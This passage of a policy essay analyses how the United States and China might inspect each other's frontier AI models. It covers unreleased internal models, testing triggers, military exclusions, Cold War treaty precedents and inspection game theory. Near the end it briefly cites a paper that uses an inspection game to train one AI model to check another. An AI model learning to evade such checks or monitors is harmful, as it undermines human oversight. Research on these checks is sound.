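So the ratios are a reasonable way to compare dates, but a model with 4.7 times the horizon is not 4.7 times as dangerous. Even one month's 20% growth could matter if it allowed a model to finish a network attack that earlier models could not.

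### Models that developers keep to themselves

An agreement to test models "before release" would not cover any model that its developer never releases. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of its system card. That was at least five weeks before Anthropic announced the model in April and made it available only to selected partners. If "release" meant sale to the general public, the agreement would never have entitled inspectors to test Mythos Preview.

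Unreleased models can be very useful inside a company. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), during pre-release testing the two models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If a model speeds up AI research, it can widen a state's lead before anyone outside has seen it.

The best outside evidence on internal models comes from METR's study of Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test scores for internal models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped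 once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models' scores rule that out. A rival that tests only released models may therefore underestimate both the other side's lead and how fast it is growing.

This evidence covers one company and is hard to convert into a gap in months. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". If Anthropic won't let a trusted evaluator publish this information, it would be very unlikely to show it to inspectors from China.

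In its report on GPT-4.5, METR (2025) wrote that tests before deployment do not address the risks of internal use, and in its report on GPT-5, it recommended that developers ideally evaluate those risks before or during training. Tying inspections to release could make the problem worse, because a developer could avoid inspection by keeping its best model in-house.

### Choosing a trigger

| Arrangement | What the host gives up | What the evaluator gives up |
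|---|---|---|
| Test at the end of training | The most advance knowledge of its abilities and plans | Assurance that the tested version is the one people will use |
| Test at first internal use | Secrecy about its internal models | An easy way to check that the host reported the right date |
| Test shortly before release | A few weeks of secrecy | Any view of models the host never releases |
| Test after a fixed delay | Little, if the delay is long enough | Early warning, and perhaps any influence on the release |
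| Early test with sealed results | Some secrecy, if testers talk | The details behind the conclusion |

"The end of training" is an ambiguous trigger for access, because developers often keep training a model after the main run and may sell several versions of it. Negotiators would have to define the trigger more narrowly, for example by tying it to the first version that the developer puts through its own safety tests.

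First internal use is closer to when a model can start to matter. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover internal use, and recommend new reviews after major changes because findings can become misleading within days or weeks. But a rival can't tell when a company's staff start using a model without access to company records, which could be as sensitive as the model itself.

Anthropic has an internal threshold that doesn't depend on a release. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on METR's study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed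 it. Rival states would do better to agree on a date, because observers with similar evidence can disagree about whether such a threshold has been reached.

A delay could start at first internal use instead of release. With a three-month delay, inspectors could have tested Mythos Preview from late May 2026, whether or not Anthropic sold it to the public. By then, on METR's trend, the company's newest internal model might have had a time horizon up to 1.8 times as long, and Anthropic could have kept the newer model private. The rival would still get a warning about every important model, though a late one.

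If results were sealed, testers could work before release but would report only a conclusion until an agreed date. METR's study of Anthropic worked somewhat like this. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. A rival state would have to trust the testers, though, and if it sent its own staff, they would still remember what they had seen. A neutral team would solve that problem if both states could agree on one. Its report could be as short as a yes or no on whether a model can plan an attack on a power grid, which would reveal much less about the host's lead than a set of scores.

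The two states could also agree to grant access at different times. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights will soon give away every level of access to the model, so early testing is one of the few things it can still offer. American testers would learn about dangerous abilities before anyone could download them. In return, American developers could give Chinese testers official black-box access to closed models after release, when they would give up the least by doing so. Beijing might object that only its companies had to show unfinished work, but those companies would lose only a few weeks of secrecy about models they were about to publish.

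## Military and classified systems left out

Inspectors learn only about the models the agreement covers, however well two states time their tests. Most existing rules and agreements on AI leave out military systems, and an access agreement between the United States and China would probably do the same.

### How existing texts exclude defence

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor, according to the amended text in *Article 2 Scope*. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a system that also has civilian customers. If an army uses a civilian system, "with or without modification", that use falls outside the Act, as the explanatory passage in DATUREX's *Recital 24* confirms.

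The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, whereas the same article's exemption for scientific research mentions both. So a developer probably couldn't avoid the AI Office's oversight by selling its model to an army as well as to the public. But the rules on models apply only to models placed on the European market, so they wouldn't cover a model built for one army and never sold.

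The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the EU, drew a broader exclusion in its convention on AI, which does not cover national defence. Each state may also choose not to apply the convention to national security, as long as the state respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Dual-use systems remain covered as far as they serve other purposes, according to an explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The negotiators took the wording on defence from the organization's founding statute rather than writing it for AI.

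These boundaries are hard to enforce. SecurityWeek objected that when tensions are high, a country can call almost anything a matter of national security. Verfassungsblog points out that even lawyers struggle to separate national security, which the EU Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. A system that searches crowds for terrorists could plausibly fall under either.

The United Nations addresses military and non-military AI separately. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue, both limited to the "non-military domain". A separate General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirms that international law applies to military AI.

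The government testers have similar limits. CAISI works mainly on commercial AI, and its tests in classified settings examine companies' models, not the armed forces' own systems. The computer security standards of its parent agency, NIST, bind national security systems only if the officials in charge of them agree. UK AISI also tests companies' models, and China's filing system covers only services offered to the public. None of these bodies has authority over a military model, so none could promise a rival access to one.

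### The Shenzhen understanding

The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi concerns military AI but is vague. AsiaOne quotes two versions from Bessent. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might violate the first version but not the second.

The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither government announced a way to verify it. Biden and Xi's narrower commitment in Lima in November 2024, to keep humans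 in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, also had no means of verification.

Access to models would not help much in verifying whether a person has to approve a strike, because that depends on the command software and the army's procedures, which the model's weights don't record. Inspectors could watch an exercise in which an officer approved every target, but the army could remove that step the next day. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds would also meet a requirement for human involvement, at least on paper.

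### Why models are harder to separate than missiles

AI models are harder for inspectors to count than long-range missiles, because a model is a file that can be copied, while each missile is a large object that needs a silo, a vehicle or a submarine. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Someone could carry a copy into a classified network while the original stayed on sale to the public.

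American developers already serve civilian customers as well as the military and security agencies. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that serve American security agencies and refuse less often when handling classified material. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

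The Chinese evidence is less direct, because it comes mostly from procurement records and American officials. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the Chinese military's procurement records. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms company Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. A tender or a display at a trade fair doesn't prove that the army uses a system in the field. Still, any army can download DeepSeek's weights without asking the company.

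Fine-tuning a copy for military use needs no special building or test range. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for intelligence work. Outsiders learned of this because the researchers published a paper. A military user may not even need a separate copy. Anthropic believes the person whose surveillance data passed through Moonshot's service to Claude was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

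### What a check on civilian models can prove

If a state may exempt any model from inspection by labeling it military, a check on its civilian models gives only a lower bound on what the state can do. Inspectors would measure its best civilian model, but its best military model could be more capable.

Suppose an agreement bans models that complete a simulated attack on a power grid in more than 50% of tries, but exempts military systems from inspection. A state has three models, which succeed in 10%, 40% and 70% of tries. If it labels the third model military, the inspectors test only the other two, find a maximum success rate of 40%, and report that the state has complied.

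How much a clean result is worth depends on how likely the state is to relabel. Let p be the rival's initial estimate of the chance that the state has a model that can plan the attack, and let r be the chance that the state would label such a model military. If the inspectors always find the ability in any model they test, then after a clean inspection the chance that the state has such a model is

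pr / (pr + 1 − p).

With p at 50%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the state would relabel (r) | Chance that it has such a model, after a clean inspection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% |

The rival learns nothing from the inspection if the state would always relabel, but the inspection is fairly convincing if the state would relabel only one time in ten. Even an imperfect limit on relabelling could therefore be valuable.

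Relabelling a model as military-only costs its developer sales to the public, but a state can avoid much of this loss by keeping a restricted version on sale. For example, Washington could have classified Mythos 5 and let Anthropic go on selling Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

The lower bound is still useful. If a civilian model can plan the attack, the rival knows the state has this ability and can start improving its own defences. The bound also covers much of the danger from criminals and terrorists, who mostly have to use models they can buy or download. Two governments that mainly want to keep biological weapons away from such groups could leave out their military models and lose relatively little.

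Deeper access also tightens the bound when the military version is a fine-tuned copy of a civilian model. Inspectors who could fine-tune the civilian model on attack examples might get it to perform nearly as well as the military version. They would still miss anything the military had added from secret data, such as software flaws known only to the state's intelligence agencies.

The bound is of little use to a state that fears a surprise attack by the other's armed forces, because the inspectors would not see the models those forces use.

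### How nuclear and chemical inspectors have dealt with secrecy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The United States accepts some IAEA inspections voluntarily, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them of the countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. The US Additional Protocol with the IAEA took effect in 2009 and gave inspectors wider access, but it excludes activities that the United States decides are of "direct national security significance," along with the places and information associated with them.

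Under an agreement between the United States and the IAEA, in force since 1980, inspectors may choose which facilities to visit from a list. The United States can add facilities to the list or remove them as it sees fit, so the relabelling loophole is already written into a nuclear inspection agreement.

Excluding military sites from nuclear inspections in the United States does little harm, because nobody relies on these inspections to find out whether the country has nuclear weapons. They were meant to show other countries that the United States would accept some of the same burdens on its civilian industry. An AI agreement with an equally broad exclusion could serve a similar diplomatic purpose, but it could not show that a state lacked a dangerous model.

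Non-nuclear states have a narrower exception. The IAEA's 1972 standard agreement with them lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The state must notify the IAEA, promise not to use the material for weapons, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition, but it doesn't have to share classified information about the submarine. Inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use.

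The Chemical Weapons Convention does not exclude military sites. If one country suspects another of a violation, it can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere on the other's territory. The host can protect its secrets through managed access, which lets it withhold sensitive items if it makes every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. It can, for example:

- cover equipment and remove papers
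- log off computers
- restrict chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them

By 2025, no country had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's 28 years. Managed access has therefore been used in trial runs and routine visits, but not in the kind of confrontation the negotiators designed it for.

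### What could carry over to AI

The two states could declare a boundary around their classified networks and data centers. Inspectors could test any model outside it but none inside. This would at least stop a state from calling a model military after an inspector had asked to see it. The United States can change its list of nuclear facilities at will, but a host should not be able to do the same with this boundary.

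Limits on relabelling could follow the rule for submarine fuel. A state would have to give notice and let inspectors test a model before moving it across the boundary. Any model that had ever been on public sale would stay open to inspection, whoever else used it. To track a model, the developer could record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights. The hash would reveal nothing about the weights, but it would show whether a later file was identical. Even slight fine-tuning changes the hash completely, so hashes could not identify military versions fine-tuned from the original.

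A version of managed access might work for a single test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure hardware that runs only code approved by both sides and keeps each side's sensitive data from the other. Inspectors could then run an agreed test on a classified model and learn only whether it passed, much like a chemical analysis that checks only for banned substances. But according to the paper, current AI chips are probably not secure enough against a determined state. The inspectors would also need to know that the host had supplied the right model.

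#### Counting chips instead of opening models

Compute accounting looks more promising for classified sites, because it measures a state's computing power instead of what its models can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The operator then accounts for how it used the chips, to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a banned training run. An army would not want to explain its work, so the accounts could treat every hour on a classified chip as training.

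Suppose a classified site has 3,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. In 90 days the site could perform

3,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ calculations,

just under the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk. In a year it could perform about four times as many, so a cap on chips would delay a large training run but not prevent it.

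A limit on the connections between chips would be stricter. In one version the paper describes, each group of 128 chips has fast internal links but very slow links to the outside. The chips can still answer text prompts, but the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so an army could keep using its models without showing them to anyone.

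Neither limit would stop fine-tuning. The 3,000 chips could complete a fine-tuning run of 10²² calculations in less than two and a half hours. A state could also train a model secretly at a civilian site and move it into the classified network, so the accounts would have to cover large civilian data centers too. Better training methods could make a fixed limit too generous within a few years. Undeclared chips would not appear in the accounts.

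The two kinds of check could partly offset each other's weaknesses. If compute accounting showed that a classified site could not have trained a powerful model from scratch, its best model would probably be a copy or descendant of one trained elsewhere. Inspectors could then fine-tune the leading civilian models to estimate what the military versions could do. Fine-tuning closed models would require at least grey-box access, which neither government is known to get routinely from its own developers. The compute accounting would require armies to reveal how many AI chips they have, which they may consider nearly as sensitive as the models.

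## Equal inspection quotas between unequal parties

Inspectors who count chips learn how much computing power a state has, but little about how its models work. Cold War arms inspectors also mostly counted and measured. Two treaties gave Washington and Moscow equal rights to do this, although they were unequal in what they had and what they kept secret.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had about twice as many of these missiles as the United States, but NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987) gives both sides the same inspection rights. Most of the figures below come from the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) on the treaty.

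| | United States | Soviet Union and successors |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 |
| Sites declared | 31 | 133 |
| Short-notice inspections it could make each year | 20 for 3 years, 15 for 5 years, 10 for 5 years | The same |
| Plants under permanent watch | 1 | 1 |
| All inspections it made in 13 years | 851 | 540 |

Each side could make 185 short-notice inspections in total: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. The equal quotas favored the Soviet Union because the United States had fewer sites to inspect. If every short-notice inspection in a year with a quota of 20 had gone to a different site, Soviet inspectors could have visited about 65% of the American sites, and American inspectors only 15% of the Soviet ones.

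But the quota applied to only one kind of inspection. Each side could also check nearly all of the other's declared sites at the start, and inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed. The side with more sites and missiles had to host more of these visits, which is probably the main reason the Americans made so many more inspections overall. The short-notice visits were mostly a precaution against missiles returning to old sites. Even so, the CIA's deputy director told senators in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that the inspections could not rule out a hidden Soviet missile.

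#### What the inspectors could see

In a short-notice INF inspection, a team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The host had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection could last 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history. The inspectors brought tape measures, scales, flashlights, compasses and a radiation detector, according to another chapter, *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*.

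Inspectors could search buildings and vehicles large enough to hold a banned item, but could examine the missiles only from the outside. If they wanted a photograph, the host took it with the inspectors' instant camera and each side kept a print. These rules come from the treaty's inspection protocol, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists. A Soviet inspector could confirm the length of a Pershing II missile but would learn almost nothing about how to build its guidance system.

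Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's missile plants, but they could not go inside. The Americans watched Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets watched Magna, in Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans needed to be at Votkinsk because the plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and they left the plant in similar canisters. The Americans could tell the missiles apart by X-raying the railcars, because the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year.

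The Soviets had less to find at Magna, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The United States had no plant like Votkinsk to offer and, according to the official history, chose Magna "for reasons of reciprocity". If, after the treaty's first two years, the Soviets went a year without assembling missiles like the SS-25, both teams would have to leave.

Another rule had equal terms but affected only one side. Up to six times a year, each state could ask the other to open the roofs at a base for long-range, road-mobile missiles, so that satellites could photograph them. Only the Soviet Union had such missiles in service.

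The X-rays caused the most serious dispute. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about safety, joint procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. In March they sent three missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans protested, experts from both sides spent five days at the plant, and the X-rays resumed under revised procedures by the end of the month. The later START treaty on long-range missiles kept the inspectors at Votkinsk but dropped the X-rays. According to DTRA, the American defense agency that took over the inspections, START instead required a unique identifier on each SS-25 that left the plant.

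#### An American retreat

The United States originally proposed far more intrusive inspections, at "any time and place", in March 1987, and the Soviets surprised it by accepting, according to the National Security Archive (2019). That August, Reagan approved a much narrower proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the CIA, NSA, FBI and Department of Energy did not want Soviet inspectors near intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany worried about their own bases.

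Equal terms therefore limited how much access either side could demand. Washington might change its mind in the same way over AI. Its negotiators could ask to fine-tune China's unreleased models, and then find that American developers and the NSA would never let Chinese inspectors fine-tune American ones.

### Open Skies

#### The Soviet refusal in 1955

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange information about their military sites and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, rejected the idea at the buffet that evening. In *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, Bohlen (1955) described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative".

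Khrushchev argued that the flights would only confirm the fragmentary information each side's intelligence services already had. He also wanted to reduce armaments first, while Eisenhower's plan would leave them as they were or even let them grow. Premier Nikolai Bulganin sent further objections in September. In October the United States offered to include its overseas bases, but the Soviets still refused, according to a chronology in an ICAAD archive.

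Both sides would have received the same kind of access, but it would have been worth more to the United States. The Soviet Union kept far more of its territory secret, while Soviet officials could buy photographs of America in shops. The Federation of American Scientists' *Soviet-Bloc Intelligence Activities*, an FBI report, lists 15 aerial photographs of Minneapolis and St. Paul that two of them bought in October 1953. Other purchases covered an Air Force base and a naval air station in Texas. Eisenhower was therefore offering the Soviets better access to information they could already partly get, in exchange for information the United States badly wanted. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union without permission.

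Chinese officials who worry about exposing weaknesses might see an offer of mutual inspections in much the same way. But the situation in AI is partly reversed, because Chinese developers are the ones that publish their weights.

#### The 1992 treaty

The United States, Canada and 22 European countries, including Russia, signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and it took effect in January 2002, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Treaty on Open Skies* (2017). The treaty gives each member a passive quota, which the Government of Canada's copy of the treaty defines as the number of observation flights a state must accept. The quota is 42 a year for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Smaller countries have smaller quotas, such as 12 for Germany.

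As with the INF sites, equal quotas did not provide equal coverage. Russia and Belarus together are almost 1.8 times as large as the United States, so 42 flights would cover their territory more thinly than that of the United States. Members also did not use their full quotas. The first distribution, in the treaty annex kept by the Federation of American Scientists, gave the United States eight flights a year over Russia and Belarus and gave Germany three.

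Optical cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimeters, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's design. The host could examine the aircraft before the flight and put its own officers on board. Any member could get copies of the images from any flight.

American satellites could already photograph Russia in more detail, more often and without Russia's permission, so a flight added little to what Washington knew. America's allies gained more, because most European members had no reconnaissance satellites, according to two researchers in Hamburg quoted by The Moscow Times (2020). The United States still benefited indirectly, because it could discuss the shared images openly with allies without revealing what its satellites could do.

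The Russian Foreign Ministry denied that the treaty favored Russia and complained that Russia had to host many more flights than any other member. The quotas were equal, but NATO members did not fly over one another, so most of them used their flights on Russia and its neighbors.

From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometers. The United States later responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said Russia appeared to be using images from its flights to plan missile strikes on critical infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times (2021). Collecting the images was legal, so his complaint was about how Russia used them.

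The United States left the treaty in November 2020. Russia worried that the NATO members still in the treaty would keep passing images of its territory to Washington, and it announced its withdrawal in January 2021. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that, according to Russia, Washington had not supported its proposals to save the treaty. Russia formally left that December.

If the two states swapped AI tests, CAISI's downloads of Chinese models would reduce the value of the official tests, much as the satellites reduced the value of flights. Allies without a capable testing institute might gain more if the two states shared the results with them.

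### Quotas that follow the number of sites

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set equal limits on the weapons of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each bloc could have 20,000 tanks and 2,000 attack helicopters, for example, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). But each state's inspection quota was proportional to its number of "objects of verification", which were mainly military units and storage sites with weapons that the treaty limited. After the initial reductions, each state had to accept inspections equal to 15% of that number every year.

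The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that a state could not refuse an inspection of a declared site within its quota. It could still protect some secrets, for example by shrouding sensitive equipment when inspectors looked inside certain armored vehicles, according to *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*.

If the INF Treaty had used the same 15% rule, the Soviet Union would have had to accept about 20 short-notice inspections in the first year and the United States about 5. A percentage lets each side inspect the same share of the other's sites, but the side with more sites hosts more visits. Moscow might have found these unequal numbers harder to defend at home, since it was already destroying more missiles.

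### Why equal rights were acceptable

Both sides could accept equal INF inspection quotas mainly because each inspection revealed so little. An extra visit took up the host's time and caused some embarrassment, but the visitors could not learn from it how to build a better missile. So neither side had to worry much about whether its 20 inspections were worth exactly as much as the other's.

Both sides were also about to destroy all of the missiles, so they had less reason to protect the details. Gorbachev still had to justify the unequal cuts to his colleagues, but the Soviet Union did not have to accept a permanent disadvantage in these missiles, because neither side would have any left. Two states that tested each other's AI models would keep the models, and one state would probably still be ahead.

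Several INF rules have an approximate equivalent for AI, but they would work less well.

| INF rule | Possible AI equivalent | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Measure missiles from the outside | Ask a model questions | The answers can train another model |
| Search only spaces large enough for a banned item | Test only models above a certain size | Developers can distill abilities into smaller models |
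| Watch the exits during an inspection | Stop the host from moving models during a test | The host may already have a copy elsewhere |
| Let the host take the photographs | Let the host run the questions and record the answers | The host learns the questions and can train its next model on them |
| Open a missile canister eight times a year | Allow a few white-box tests a year | One test could be enough to copy the weights |

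The most important difference from missile inspections is that querying a model can copy some of its abilities, so a quota on the number of tests doesn't limit leakage very well. Twenty tests of 10,000 questions each would produce 200,000 answers, more than Anthropic first accused DeepSeek of collecting. Negotiators would also need to limit the number of questions and decide who may keep the answers, much as the two sides at Votkinsk had to agree on how to store the X-ray tapes.

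If only a score could leave the host's computers, a test would be more like measuring a missile. But the inspectors would have to trust an automatic grader, or read the answers in a secure room and leave their notes behind.

### Equal quotas for unequal numbers of models

Suppose the leading state has 12 frontier models, the trailing state has 4, and one model in each state breaks the agreement. The inspectors don't know which one, so they choose models at random. If a test always detects a violation, the chance of catching a state's violation is the share of its models that the inspectors test.

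| Rule | Tests of the leading state | Chance of catching its violation | Tests of the trailing state | Chance of catching its violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tests each | 4 | 33% | 4 | 100% |
| 25% of each state's models | 3 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Every model once | 12 | 100% | 4 | 100% |

Equal quotas give the leading state much more assurance than they give the trailing state, which could partly make up for the leading state's greater leakage. The trailing state might reasonably object that all of its models were open to inspection while two-thirds of its rival's were not.

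A percentage quota removes that objection but doesn't make leakage equal. The leading state's best model probably contains most of what its rival wants to copy, so a single test of it could leak more than tests of the other 11 combined. The inspectors would also ask for the best model first instead of choosing at random.

If the trailing state had already released three of its four models with open weights, the leading state could test those three at home and would need only one official test. The other three tests in its equal quota would be almost worthless to it, but the trailing state could still use all four of its own.

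Negotiators would also have to define what counts as one model. The INF Treaty counted the longest stage of some missiles as a whole missile, so that neither side could avoid the limits by taking missiles apart. An AI developer can produce many versions of one model by fine-tuning it slightly. If the leading state declared 60 versions instead of 12 models, four random tests would cover only 7% of them. Under the 25% rule, it would have to accept 15 tests. That would give it less reason to inflate the number, but it might try to declare too few. One solution is to count all versions fine-tuned from the same original as one model and let the inspectors choose which version to test.

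#### Equal wording for unequal access

The INF Treaty also gave two states different things under the same wording. Each side had the right to watch one plant, but the Americans could watch an active missile plant, while the Soviets could watch only one that no longer made banned missiles.

An AI agreement could use the same method to exchange early tests of Chinese models for later tests of American ones. Its text would refer to open-weight and closed models, not countries. Beijing would probably find this easier to accept than a text that openly required more access from China.

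The United States could also open a site like Magna to inspection, such as an older data center that no longer trained frontier models. It would give up little by doing so, and Beijing could point to American sites that Chinese inspectors had visited. But Gorbachev accepted a poor exchange of factories because he wanted the INF Treaty. China would have less reason to accept a token American site if it did not want an AI agreement as much.

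## How much access to concede: inspection games

Negotiators who set a quota on the tests a state must accept still have to work out how many tests, and how deep, would make cheating unattractive. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited means faces a party that has promised to obey a rule but might gain by breaking it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control problems of the 1960s. Researchers have since applied it to accounting and environmental monitoring.

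### Why inspections are random

Suppose two states have agreed not to build a model that can plan an attack on a power grid. One state, the inspector, decides whether to test the newest model of the other state, the host. The host decides whether to break the agreement. The payoffs below are invented, with the inspector's listed first.

| | Host complies | Host breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector tests the model | −1, 0 | −7, −4 |
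| Inspector does not test it | 0, 0 | −10, +4 |

A test lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and has an 80% chance of detecting a breach. The host gains 4 from an undetected breach and loses 6 from a detected one, so its average payoff from a breach when the inspector tests is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −4. The inspector loses 10 from an undetected breach and 5 from a detected one. Even a detected breach is a loss because the agreement was meant to prevent it.

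No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always tests, the host complies and the tests waste money. If the inspector then stops testing, the host breaks the rule, and the inspector wants to test again. The only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, is a mixed one in which both sides choose at random. The inspector tests half the time, so the host gains zero on average from cheating. The host cheats a quarter of the time, so the inspector loses 2.5 on average whether it tests or not.

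*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyzes ticket checks on Munich's public transport in the same way. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare. Munich's figures roughly met this condition, but the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognize them. A state that can tell when a test is coming has the same advantage.

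A host that cheats a quarter of the time would hardly satisfy a rival. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, found that the inspector does better by announcing its random plan in advance. The host can't respond by threatening to cheat, because it has already promised to comply. If the inspector commits to testing slightly more than half the time, the host does best by always complying, and the inspector's loss falls from 2.5 to about 0.5. This requires the host to believe the announcement, so the two states might hold a public lottery to decide whether each new model is tested.

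Without such a commitment, a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating. If the penalty in the example rises from 6 to 16, the inspector tests only 25% of the time, and the host still cheats 25% of the time, because the cheating rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which uses an inspection game to train one AI model to check another, calls this the "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments it cites, heavier punishment reduced inspection, but offenders responded to punishment more than the theory predicts. If the inspector commits to an announced plan, the paradox disappears, and the heavier penalty lets the inspector deter cheating with half as many tests.

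#### Spreading a few inspections over a year

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over a fixed period or series of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives general formulas for games of this kind.

Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in 12 months, the host plans one breach, and the host would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. The inspector should inspect with probability 1/13 in each of the first 11 months and 2/13 in the last. But the host can see when the inspection has happened and then cheat safely for the rest of the year, so it can expect 11/13, or about 85%, of the gain from a successful breach. With six inspections, this falls to about 18%.

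A small annual quota of model tests would have the same weakness. A separate lottery for every new model avoids it, because the host never knows that the inspector has run out of tests.

### How often and how deeply to test

A deeper test is more likely to find a breach, so the inspector can use it less often. Let

- q be the chance that the inspector tests the model
- d be the chance that a test detects a breach
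- g be the host's gain from an undetected breach
- p be its loss if the inspector catches it.

The inspector catches a breach with probability qd, so on average the host gets

(1 − qd)g − qdp

from cheating and zero from complying. Cheating doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means that

qd ≥ g / (g + p).

With g = 4 and p = 6, as in the example above, qd has to be at least 0.4. The next table assumes that a black-box test detects 30% of breaches, a grey-box test 50% and a white-box test 80%. The leakage per test comes from the earlier invented example of a leading and a trailing state.

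| Level of access | Chance of detection (d) | Testing needed (q) | Leading host: leakage per test | Leading host: expected leakage | Trailing host: leakage per test | Trailing host: expected leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.3 | Impossible (133%) | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Grey-box | 0.5 | 80% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| White-box | 0.8 | 50% | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

Black-box tests never deter cheating here, because even if the inspector tests every model, the host still gains 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average by breaking the rule. Grey-box and white-box tests both deter cheating, but frequent grey-box tests burden the leading state less than occasional white-box ones.

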